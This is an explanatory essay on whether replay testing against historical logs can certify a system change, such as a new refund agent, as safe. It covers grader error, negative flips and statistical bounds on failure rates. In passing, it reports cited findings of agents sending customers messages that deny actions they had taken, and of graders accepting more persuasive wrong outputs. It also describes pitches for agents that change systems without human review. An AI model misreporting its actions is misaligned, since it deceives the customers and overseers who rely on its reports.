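# Whether checking a system change against historical data can certify that it is safe to release

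## What the claim says and what it could mean

Software companies regularly change the systems they run, for instance by shipping new code, tightening a fraud rule, rewording a language model's instructions or replacing the model with a newer one. Any such candidate change can break something that used to work, so many companies use a release gate, a rule that lets a candidate change go live only if it passes stated checks. The easiest data to obtain for those checks is historical data, meaning the inputs the current system has already received, its outputs and, where known, the consequences. For example, an engineer might run last month's inputs through the new version and examine the outputs.

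Formal verification checks a system without using past cases. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of the property the system must have, and then prove mathematically that the system (or a model of it) meets the specification on every input the proof covers. The idea that a system should change only on proof is decades old in AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a later system, calls requiring such a proof impractical.

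Vendors now sell both kinds of check and describe both as "verified", "validated" or "proven". Whether a check against historical data can certify a change as safe depends on which meaning of these words is intended.

### Who claims what

Forward Networks' datasheet *Forward Predict* (2026) has the boldest wording. It describes a tool that runs proposed routing and firewall changes against a software model of the customer's network. The company calls the model mathematically accurate and describes the result as "Not an estimate. Not a guess." Forward's chief AI officer, Nikhil Handigol, promises in Help Net Security's *Forward launches Predict to test network changes before deployment* that engineers will "start operating on certainty". According to SiliconANGLE's *Forward launches Predict to verify network changes before they reach production* (2026), the company also pitches the tool as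 a foundation for networks in which AI agents propose, validate and execute changes without human intervention.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a narrower claim about changes. Its IAM Access Analyzer examines the policies that set who may do what in a customer's account. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes checks "backed by mathematic proof" that detect, for instance, when an updated policy is more permissive than the previous version.

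Some claims about proof concern checks on a model's individual outputs, rather than whether a change is safe to release. In *Prove It, Part 1*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) write on AWS's behalf that startups need "mathematical certainty", and that with a proof "There is no confidence interval." One product they describe checks each answer of a running chatbot against rules that the customer has supplied. Midas (2026), a startup, wants results "proven before they are allowed through", where the results are also a model's outputs. A company could install such a filter and still not know how often the next version of its model will produce outputs that fail the check.

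Other vendors use the same vocabulary for tests on past cases. Distyl operates a customer-support system that handles millions of conversations a month for a Fortune 50 company, and it runs the old and new versions on production conversations before a change goes live. Distyl's *The Validation Gap in Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the human expert receives "proof that the fix addresses the issue" and causes no further regressions. It later says the expert decides whether the evidence passes a "sniff test". The expert is judging a comparison of scores on a chosen set of cases, which may be good evidence but is not proof in the mathematical sense. Distyl adds that the client's net promoter score, a survey measure of customer satisfaction, improved within weeks, but gives no figure.

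A founder's launch post in Y Combinator's *Chronicle Labs* describes logs that a team can replay "to prove your agent will actually work". Amigo's *Charter* includes a step called "Prove before deploying", which consists of simulation and statistical testing. Some companies describe the same practice more carefully. The payments company Stripe checks which of a merchant's past payments a new fraud rule would match, to help the merchant "estimate its future impact". Macha's *Agent Simulations*, documentation for a tool that reruns customer-service agents on old tickets, warns that simulations "don't guarantee production parity".

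In *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, Chen and Nalla describe a service at the monitoring company Datadog that rewrites its own code for adding up customers' metrics and checks the changes using both proof and historical data. A language model proposes a faster version. A tool called Verus proves safety properties of the decoding libraries that version calls, such as valid memory access and the absence of overflow. The service then runs the new version on real messages withheld from the model and rejects it if the hash (a short fingerprint) of its output differs from that of the old code's output. In one run, throughput rose from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, and no human reviewed the change.

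The pipeline is impressive, but its proof covers only the libraries. The rewritten function is the new part of the code, and the only evidence that it still computes the right sums comes from the held-back historical messages.

### What "safe" has to mean first

A hypothetical company wants to replace its refund-approval agent, an AI system that reads a customer's request, looks up the order and either pays or refuses. The company has 100,000 logged requests and expects 1,000,000 new ones a month, so in about three days the new agent will handle as many requests as the log contains. Any wrongful payment counts as a failure. The failure rate is the probability that a request drawn from those the new agent will handle ends in a failure.

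"Wrongful" needs a precise definition before anyone can test or prove a claim that uses it. A payment might be wrongful because it breaks the written refund policy, and a reviewer can often check this from the order record. It might also be wrongful because the customer lied about a broken parcel, which no log can establish.

The definition also counts an agent that refuses every request as safe. Such an agent never makes a wrongful payment, so it would pass any replay, have a failure rate of zero, and be trivial to prove safe. Unless the company adds a requirement about customers it does owe money, its release gate will pass a useless agent.

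Somani (2026), in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary*, counts this forced clarity among the benefits of formal methods, because a team has to say which inputs are in scope, which behaviours it forbids and which conditions must always hold. His example is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for recovering welfare debts, which sent out false debt notices because of an invalid assumption about how to average income over time. Somani blames reliance on sampling, but the case seems to me a better lesson about specifications. If engineers had taken the averaging rule as their specification, they could have proved that the code followed it, and the notices would still have been false. *Formal Verification*, an essay by a specialist in the field, warns that proving a rule which does not match the true objective can leave people worse off, with "a false sense of security".

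One way around the difficulty is to specify how the new system may differ from the old one. AWS offers a check that determines whether an updated policy allows any access that the existing policy did not. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be "never pay where the old agent would have refused". Such a specification is easy to write, but it inherits every mistake of the old system, since a wrongful payment that the old agent would also have made doesn't violate it. AWS's check can also compare a policy with a reference policy that expresses the customer's security standards. The proof then depends on the reference policy, and AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* makes the customer responsible for testing whether its sample reference policies suit the environment.

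### Three statements behind one phrase

Suppose the company has settled on a definition and announces that its new refund agent is "mathematically verified". Let *x* be a request, *D* the set of 100,000 recorded requests, and *P* the distribution that future requests will come from. Let *F*(*x*) = 1 if the new agent makes a wrongful payment on *x*, and 0 otherwise. The announcement could mean any of the following.

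- *Clean replay*: for all *x* in *D*, *F*(*x*) = 0.
- *Bounded failure rate*: with confidence 1 − δ over the drawing of the sample, the probability that *F*(*x*) = 1, for *x* drawn from *P*, is at most ε.
- *Proved property*: for all *x* in *X*, the set of all possible requests covered by the proof, the agent's output on *x* meets the specification φ.

A clean replay means that the company ran its log through the new agent and found no wrongful payment among the 100,000 results. The claim covers only those requests and, strictly, only that run. Buliani and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a second replay of the same log might give different results.

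A bound on the failure rate is a claim about future requests. The company might claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1 request in 10,000 leads to a wrongful payment. At 1,000,000 requests a month, that limit would allow an average of 100 wrongful payments a month. The 95% describes the method used to compute the limit. If the company drew many samples and computed a limit from each, at most 5% of the limits would fall below the true rate.

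A proved property does not depend on a sample. For example, the company might prove that the agent never pays out more than the price of the order, whatever the customer writes. Somani contrasts testing with proof using two questions, "Did this happen in the cases we tried?" and "Can this happen at all, given these constraints?" Neither question covers a bounded failure rate, which is what most companies that check against history need.

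A clean replay does not imply a low failure rate. A program could store the 100,000 logged requests with a correct answer to each, and pay every request it does not recognise. It would replay the log without error, then pay every new wrongful claim in the following month. Chen and Nalla hold messages back because a candidate that had seen them could simply print the expected hash. An honestly built agent can also replay cleanly and still fail after release. If it fails on 1 request in 200,000, the log may well contain no such request, while a month of traffic would contain about five.

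To infer a rate from the replay, the company has to make assumptions that the replay itself does not establish. It has to assume that the logged requests are a random sample from the distribution the new agent will meet, that nobody tuned the agent on them, and that the oracle (the rule, person or grading model that decides whether an output is correct) judged correctly.

A bound on the failure rate does not guarantee that the agent behaves correctly on every input. Even if the rate is 1 in 10,000, a particular wording could make the agent pay every time, and a customer who finds that wording can send it again. Even if the rate under *P* is exactly zero, the agent could still fail on requests that *P* never produces.

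The step does work in the special case where every possible input is common enough. If each input has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, a single input that always fails would push the failure rate to at least 1 in 1,000. A limit below that figure therefore rules out such an input, with whatever confidence the limit carries. A machine with a few hundred possible inputs might meet this condition. A system that accepts free text from customers does not, because they can send an enormous number of different requests, nearly all of them with a negligible probability.

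A proof implies the weaker statements, a clean replay and a failure rate of zero, only if φ excludes every wrongful payment, the proof covers the requests in question, and the running system matches the one the proof is about. For example, an agent that provably never pays more than the order's price can still pay the full price to someone who is not entitled to a refund.

### What a certificate adds to a test

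A test result records that someone ran particular inputs through a particular version of a system and got particular outputs. A certificate is a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. The issuer must name the property, inputs and version it covers, state the conditions under which it lapses, and provide enough information for another person to check the work.

Some release gates offer a limited form of certification. AgentX's *Evaluation is the gate. Not a checkbox* includes a sample report for an agent that processes invoices. The test set is 142 historical invoices from January to March 2026. The customer sets the thresholds, and the agent sends a human the kinds of invoice on which it scored badly. Named people from the customer's finance and risk teams must sign before the agent goes live, and AgentX promises that every number is traceable to a test case. AgentX says that the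 check before deployment addresses "does this work today on representative data" and not "will this still work in 90 days".

The specimen contains no statement about invoices outside the test set. For example, it requires 99% accuracy on the total amount, which allows one error in 142 invoices but not two. The report compares the score with the threshold but gives no confidence bound, so a signatory learns how the agent did on the sample and has to guess how it would do on other invoices.

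The scope of a claimed proof needs the same scrutiny. Verifiable Labs, which builds gates for improved versions of AI agents, has machine-checked proofs of selected mathematical properties behind its gate. These proofs are about the gate, so passing through it doesn't give an agent any proved property of its own. Forward's claim depends on whether the model still matches the network. An interviewer raised this in TechRadar's *Every other industry running mission critical infrastructure solved this problem years ago*. The reply was that the software regularly collects every device's configuration and state, and that customers can take a fresh snapshot just before a change "for absolute certainty". A fresh snapshot makes it more plausible that the model matches the network, but a certificate would still have to list this as an assumption.

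For the refund agent, a certificate with a bounded failure rate might state with 95% confidence that this version makes a wrongful payment on at most 1 request in 10,000, provided that future requests come from the same distribution as the logged ones and that the reviewers labelled the logged cases correctly. Unlike the phrase "mathematically verified", this statement gives an auditor specific things to ask about, such as how the company picked the 100,000 requests, whether the developers had seen them, and who decided which payments were wrongful.

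## Replaying recorded cases through the changed system

The refund company's most direct check is to replay its 100,000 logged requests through the new agent. A replay is a regression test when it is used to check that previously acceptable behaviour is still acceptable after a change. Programmers have long run regression tests on ordinary code, mostly with small cases they wrote by hand. A log supplies far more cases, and they come from real customers.

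### How a replay gate works

For the refund agent, a replay gate would have six steps.

1. The company selects recorded requests, either the whole log or a sample that includes past incidents and large payments.
2. It fixes the environment, so that the new agent sees the order records, prices and refund policy as they stood when the customer wrote.
3. It runs the old and new agents on each request, with payments going to a test account.
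4. It compares the decisions, the amounts and the messages to the customer.
5. A person or a program sorts the differences into harmless changes, improvements and regressions.
6. The gate blocks the release if the regressions exceed a limit that the company chose beforehand.

The selection of cases needs regular updating. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* lists creating a test set once and never refreshing it as a common mistake, which lets scores "stay green while real-world failure modes go undetected".

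Keeping the environment constant takes more engineering. If the agent looks up an order that the customer has since returned, its answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the new version. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the input and output each time an agent calls its language model, calls another program or chooses its next step. On replay, a developer picks which steps run live with new code, and the tool supplies the recorded output for the others. In one test case, an agent issues a refund whose amount comes from the order number, and the fix is a cap on refunds. The test sends the model's recorded request for the oversized refund to the live refund program and checks that the cap blocks it.

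Replacing too many steps with their recorded output makes the test worthless. Chawla and Koul also tried replacing every step, including the refund program, so the new code never ran. On all six of their incidents, the test gave the same verdict on the faulty code, the fix and a harmless edit. But a step that still runs live can behave differently from the recording if it reads a clock or a database. And if the new agent asks the customer for a photograph that the old agent never requested, the log contains no reply, so the replay of that conversation cannot continue.

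Companies also differ in how they turn results into a decision. *Veritas* (Grover, Mishra and colleagues) describes a gate at the web-hosting company GoDaddy that runs whenever a developer edits an agent's prompt or swaps its model. The gate holds test conversations with the agent, scores the replies against ideal answers and blocks the change if the weighted average is below 0.75. A change can therefore pass even if the agent completely fails a critical case. If nine equally weighted critical cases score 0.9 and a tenth scores 0, the average is 0.81, which is above the threshold.

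A veto avoids this problem. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a gate for changes to the instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant. The gate runs the old and new instructions at least five times each. A confirmed failure on certain cases of unauthorised disclosure blocks the change, whatever the other scores are. The refund company could treat large wrongful payments the same way. Kicker's developers state that their gate "supplies no statistical safety guarantee".

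### What a pass proves

A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same environment, so anyone can rerun a replay and get the same result. If the program passes and the company judged the outputs correctly, the replay shows that it produces acceptable output on those exact inputs in that environment.

Replaying recorded cases tests less of the program than one might expect from the number of cases. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the corrected programs in their six incidents, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and their tests caught 51. No test built from the recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because those alterations either affected code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input unchanged. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore.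 None of the undetected alterations let the original unsafe action through, so the tests did protect against a repeat of each incident. The researchers built the six small cases themselves and used a simulated model. A log of 100,000 requests would exercise much more of the code but would leave the same kinds of gaps.

Passing a replay is weaker evidence of safety when the system uses a language model, because the model's output varies between runs. Suppose the new refund agent wrongly pays one request 10% of the time. A single replay passes with probability 0.9, and ten independent replays all pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the company would have to run the request 29 times. Doing that for the whole log would take 2.9 million runs, nearly three months' worth of traffic.

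Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) draws a parallel between flaky tests and agents. A common remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept a pass on the second attempt. Under that rule, the request that fails 10% of the time gets through the gate 99% of the time.

Some variation remains even when the model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next word. *ContractBench* (2026) ran 25 models at temperature zero, and 13.4% of model-task combinations gave different results on different runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that a coding agent's success rate ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% over ten identical runs at a higher temperature, and that this kind of variation persists at zero. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026)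 attributes the variation that remains at zero partly to how providers batch requests and spread them over machines.

The overall score is usually much steadier than the verdict on any one case. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, the standard deviation of the pass rate was 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model, yet 7 to 22 of the 100 tasks changed verdict over three runs. A company that repeats a replay and gets nearly the same total therefore can't assume that each case gave the same result.

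### Deciding which outputs are correct

Every replay needs an oracle, which is a way to judge the outputs. Software testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. The old agent's recorded decisions are the easiest candidate to obtain. Suppose that careful reviewers later determined whether each of the 100,000 requests should have been paid or refused, with these counts.

| | New agent right | New agent wrong |
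|---|---|---|
| Old agent right | 94,500 | 1,500 |
| Old agent wrong | 2,500 | 1,500 |

A gate that compares the new decisions with the old ones would flag 4,000 differences, 2,500 of which would be improvements. It would pass 1,500 requests on which both agents made the same mistake. Kicker's gate partly avoids this by also testing the new instructions for failures that the current instructions share.

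Free text is harder to compare because exact matching, which works for a decision or an amount, rejects every rewording of a message. GoDaddy's engineers therefore use embedding similarity. A model turns each reply into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, *A*·*B* / (‖*A*‖‖*B*‖). On a pair of equivalent replies, this score was 0.38 higher than a measure of shared words. That example does not show how often a wrong reply also scores well. "We have refunded your order" and "We have not refunded your order" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so their vectors may be close even though the customer has been refunded in only one case.

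The agent's message may also misdescribe what the agent did. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined 287 simulated banking episodes in which an agent broke a conduct rule. In 26.1% of them, two grading models agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had taken. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A gate that checked only the message would classify this as a correct refusal, so the refund company has to compare payments as well as wording.

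Written rules can check actions directly, for example that no refund exceeds the price of the order. But they catch only what their writers thought to forbid, and the choice of what to check can change the result completely. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, 94% of the banking runs reached the right outcome, but only 6% both reached it and followed the required process. The 6% figure depends heavily on a grading model, which can also make mistakes. Across all industries, 466 runs reached the right outcome but failed on process, and 329 of those were rejected by the grading model alone.

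Grading models can read any output and apply any instruction, so they are attractive for grading a large log. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them, including models from early 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the label 95.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.2%. Newer models may do better, and choosing between two answers is a different task from applying a refund policy. Still, an error rate of 4.4% would mean 4,400 wrong verdicts on the refund log, more than the 1,500 cases in the table that the new agent newly gets wrong. Repeating the grading would not necessarily reveal the errors. Two of the models gave almost identical verdicts across runs while strongly favouring whichever answer was in a particular position.

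The direction of a grader's errors also matters, because a strict grader wastes reviewers' time, while a lenient one lets faulty agents be released. The grading model in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested answers to legal questions, was strict. Judged against human raters, it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Small design choices can make a grader lenient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses a set-up in which a model grades each conversation twice and a split verdict counts as a pass. If each grading independently catches a bad conversation 70% of the time, the pair rejects it only 49% of the time. The grader is also given no policy document, which the paper describes as common practice. Without the refund policy, for example, a grader can judge little more than whether a reply about a refund sounds reasonable.

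Adding graders is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the 12 most confident errors that one specialised grader made on a set of medical conversations. Three language models judging the same 12 cases gave the same wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected if their errors were independent.

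#### When the grader's errors depend on the version

A company might accept an imperfect grader on the grounds that it treats both versions alike. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this assumption and found that it fails. The algebra shows why it matters. Let *D* be the true difference in success rate between the new version and the old. Let *J* be the share of the old version's correct outputs that the grader accepts minus the share of its wrong outputs that it accepts. The measured difference is then

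*J* · *D* + δ,

where δ is the contribution from any change in the grader's error rates between the versions. If the rates stay the same, δ is zero and the grader merely shrinks the difference. When two versions are close in quality, *D* is small and δ can decide the result.

Suppose the old agent decides correctly on 95% of requests and the new one on 94%. The grader accepts 98% of correct decisions from either agent. It accepts 10% of the old agent's wrong decisions but 40% of the new agent's, because the new agent's explanations for its wrong decisions are more persuasive. The old agent's measured score is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 93.6%. The new agent's score is 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.40, or 94.5%, so the gate would approve replacing the old agent even though the new one makes more wrong decisions.

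*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a way to correct for grader error. People label a sample of outputs to estimate the grader's two error rates, and a formula uses those rates to estimate the true score from the measured one. However, if the company takes the rates from the old agent's outputs, the correction makes the comparison slightly worse. The new agent's corrected score is (0.945 − 0.10) / 0.88, or about 96%, while the old agent's is 95%, which is accurate.

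Li compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions using three grading models, with the results of each project's tests as the reference. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the grader's results indicated an upgrade that the test results could not establish. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The graders also accepted more of the code that failed the tests when a more capable agent had written it, as in the example above. Project tests are imperfect, and human review of the code is still pending. Even so, the finding gives the refund company good reason to have people label a sample of both agents' current outputs on the same requests.

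### Negative flips

The 1,500 requests that the old refund agent decided correctly and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the idea to two 2021 papers, one by Yan and colleagues on image recognition and one by Xie and colleagues on language processing. Search-engine researchers had met the problem earlier. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Wang and colleagues showed in 2012 that a ranking method can improve on average and still do worse on individual queries.

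An average hides negative flips because improvements on other requests cancel them out. In the table, the old agent is right on 96,000 requests and the new one on 97,000, a gain of one percentage point. That gain is 2,500 improvements minus 1,500 negative flips, but the same two totals could include anywhere from 0 to 3,000 negative flips.

The flips can do more harm than the old errors did. Staff may have learned to check by hand only the kinds of request that the old agent handled unreliably, so new errors in the kinds it always handled well could go unnoticed. Some flips also do more harm than others. If 100 of the 1,500 are large payments to fraudsters, they could outweigh all 2,500 improvements.

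Recent measurements show that an update can raise a language model's accuracy while causing it to fail many questions it used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. On school-level mathematics, it failed only 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved. After an update to another model, Mistral, accuracy on harder mathematics rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved. Companies usually use much larger models for customer service, so these rates may not apply there.

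Sheng and Lu ran each model once per question, so some of their flips could be lucky guesses that the new model did not repeat. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced this problem by asking each of 2,000 questions ten times and counting only changes too large to be explained by run-to-run variation. Between the same two Qwen versions, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, while overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Losses outnumbered gains in law, although the new version improved in the other three subjects. Cacioli also found that, for an update of the Llama model, a single run per version missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it reported were not reliable.

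A release check can therefore count negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) separately, rerun the cases that flipped, and report them by category of request. Predicting which new requests will flip is harder. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model, and found none that worked across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, but this gave a clear net gain in only one of three trials because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one had fixed.

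### Dijkstra's remark and the reply to it

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Similarly, a wrongful payment in the replay proves that the refund agent can make such payments, but a replay with no wrongful payments doesn't show what the agent will do with any other request, or with the same request on another run.

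The usual reply is that regression suites are worth having because they catch many real faults, even if they don't prove that a change is safe. Some evidence from agents supports this. In tests of Kicker, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt two deliberately risky changes to the assistant's instructions. With one of the models, adopting the changes directly would have raised violations from 21 in 140 attack runs to 39 with the milder change and 55 with the stronger. Since both changes were designed to be harmful, the experiment provides little evidence of how the gate would handle ordinary ones.

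*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one set of 381 test conversations, the agent's automated gate failed 121, all for real faults in which the agent returned no response. In another set of 100, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grading model often flagged such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted a suspected bug in 125. The gate did not use the model's notes or scores, and reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks. Some repaired defects came back in a later version, and the gate missed those too.

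Neither study follows a regression suite through years of ordinary releases, which would test the reply better. But both suggest that a suite is good at catching the kinds of fault for which someone has written a check and connected it to the gate. The ordering agent's developers could have stopped the repaired defects from returning by adding each one to the suite, with a check on the contents of the customer's basket.

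## From no recorded failures to a bound on the failure rate

Suppose the company replays all 100,000 logged requests through the new refund agent and its reviewers find no wrongful payment. An agent that fails on 1 request in 100,000 would have no failures 37% of the time, but one that fails on 1 request in 1,000 would almost certainly fail at least once. A clean record therefore rules out high failure rates and lets us calculate an upper bound on the rate.

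### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the failure rate. A single request goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent requests all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The company chooses a small probability δ and finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = δ

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln δ. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

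*p* ≈ ln(1/δ) / *n*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The bound is therefore 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

With 100,000 clean cases, the 95% bound is 3 failures per 100,000 requests. At 1,000,000 requests a month, a perfect record on the log is therefore compatible with up to 30 wrongful payments a month. The true number may be much lower, but the company can't establish that from the log. The table gives the number of clean cases the company would need for stricter claims and how long its customers would take to send that many requests.

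| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases, 95% confidence | Clean cases, 99% confidence | Time to collect the cases for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 3 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 250 years |

If one of the 100,000 replayed requests results in a wrongful payment, the bound rises from 3 to 4.7 per 100,000, and the company would need about 158,000 cases with only one failure to get back to 3. Repairing the fault and replaying the same log until no failures remain doesn't restore the original bound, because the company has tuned the agent on its own test cases.

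Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t*₀ hours of failure-free operation survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has an even chance of doubling its record. If we count requests instead of hours, the refund agent would have an even chance of handling the next 100,000 without a wrongful payment. Its chance of handling the first month's 1,000,000 requests without one would be 100,000/1,100,000, or 9%. Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is a rather unrealistic starting point, but argue that representing it differently can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

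### What the bound assumes

Like any rate inferred from a replay, the bound holds only if the logged requests are a random sample of those the agent will receive and the oracle detects every wrongful payment. The requests must also be independent, because the derivation multiplies their individual probabilities.

An oracle that misses failures at random loosens the bound by a predictable amount. If reviewers catch 70% of wrongful payments, the bound becomes 3/(0.7 × 100,000), or about 43 wrongful payments a month instead of 30. If the oracle can never catch some kind of failure, such as a payment to a customer who lied about a broken parcel, then clean cases can't bound the rate of that failure, however many there are.

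When a company adds extra past incidents and large payments to a regression suite, the suite isn't a random sample, which the formula requires. A clean result is still reassuring, but the company can't put the number of cases into the formula, because future requests won't come in those proportions. The formula also can't show whether next month's requests will resemble last month's.

A language model's output can vary between runs, but one run per request is enough here because the failure rate averages over runs as well as requests. Running each of the 100,000 requests ten times would tell the company more about those requests, but the results would not count as a million independent cases.

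#### Near-duplicates

Near-copies of a request, like repeated runs, make the log contain less evidence than its size suggests. After a flood at a courier's warehouse, for example, thousands of customers might report lost parcels in nearly the same words, while others resend the same complaint every day until someone answers. In an extreme case, a log of 100,000 requests might contain only 5,000 distinct situations, with 20 near-copies of each. If the agent treats all copies alike, the replay has tested it 5,000 times rather than 100,000. The bound is then 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, and the clean record is compatible with 600 wrongful payments a month.

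Deleting the copies leaves only 5,000 cases, so it doesn't recover the lost evidence. If some situations had many more copies than others, deletion also changes the measured rate from failures per request to failures per situation, but the company's losses depend on failures per request.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this effect with one extra number, λ, the probability that a case fails given that the case before it failed. The probability of a clean record becomes

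(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *p*, a failure doesn't make the next case more likely to fail, and the expression reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If λ is 0.95, failures come in runs of 20 on average, and 100,000 cases provide about as much evidence as 5,000 independent ones, as in the flood example. If λ is 1, the entire log provides only as much evidence as one case. An agent with a failure rate of 10% would then have a 90% chance of showing no failures, however long the log was.

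Salako and Zhao draw on earlier research to list several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that trigger the same fault tend to arrive together, a first failure can corrupt the system's internal state, and operating conditions can get steadily harder. There is another reason to expect clusters with the refund agent, since a customer who finds wording that gets them money is likely to use it again.

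### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Thirty wrongful payments a month may be an acceptable loss for a retailer, but a common requirement in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot show that complex software meets this requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

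They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. The refund company can also replay requests much faster than customers send them, but its log contains only 100,000 requests, however fast it replays them.

Simulated customers could supply billions of requests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but they add that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. For the refund agent, the company would also have to show that simulated customers write what real customers write. Otherwise, the bound applies only to the simulation.

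Finding and fixing faults one by one doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed test data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A replay is very unlikely to find any particular such fault, but many of them together could still cause failures.

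#### Multiplying two modest rates

Combining two checks might achieve a very low failure rate. Suppose the refund company requires two separately built agents to approve each payment, and each wrongly approves 1 request in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 request in a million. Establishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes relatively few test cases, so the company appears to have shown a rate of 1 in a million without 3 million clean cases.

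The calculation fails if some requests are harder than others. Suppose 1% of requests are hard, and each agent wrongly approves 10% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each agent's overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000. But both wrongly approve 1% of the hard requests, or 1 in 10,000 of all requests. The company would make 100 wrongful payments a month instead of the one it expected.

Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would avoid assuming independence, but confirming a very low rate takes as many cases as testing a single system to the same standard.

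#### The mileage of automated cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the zero-failure bound to automated cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

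That figure assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they have fatal crashes but are 20% safer than human drivers, showing the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. A larger fleet shortens the time in proportion, so 10,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in under seven weeks. However, putting that many cars on public roads would expose the public to the system before the test was complete.

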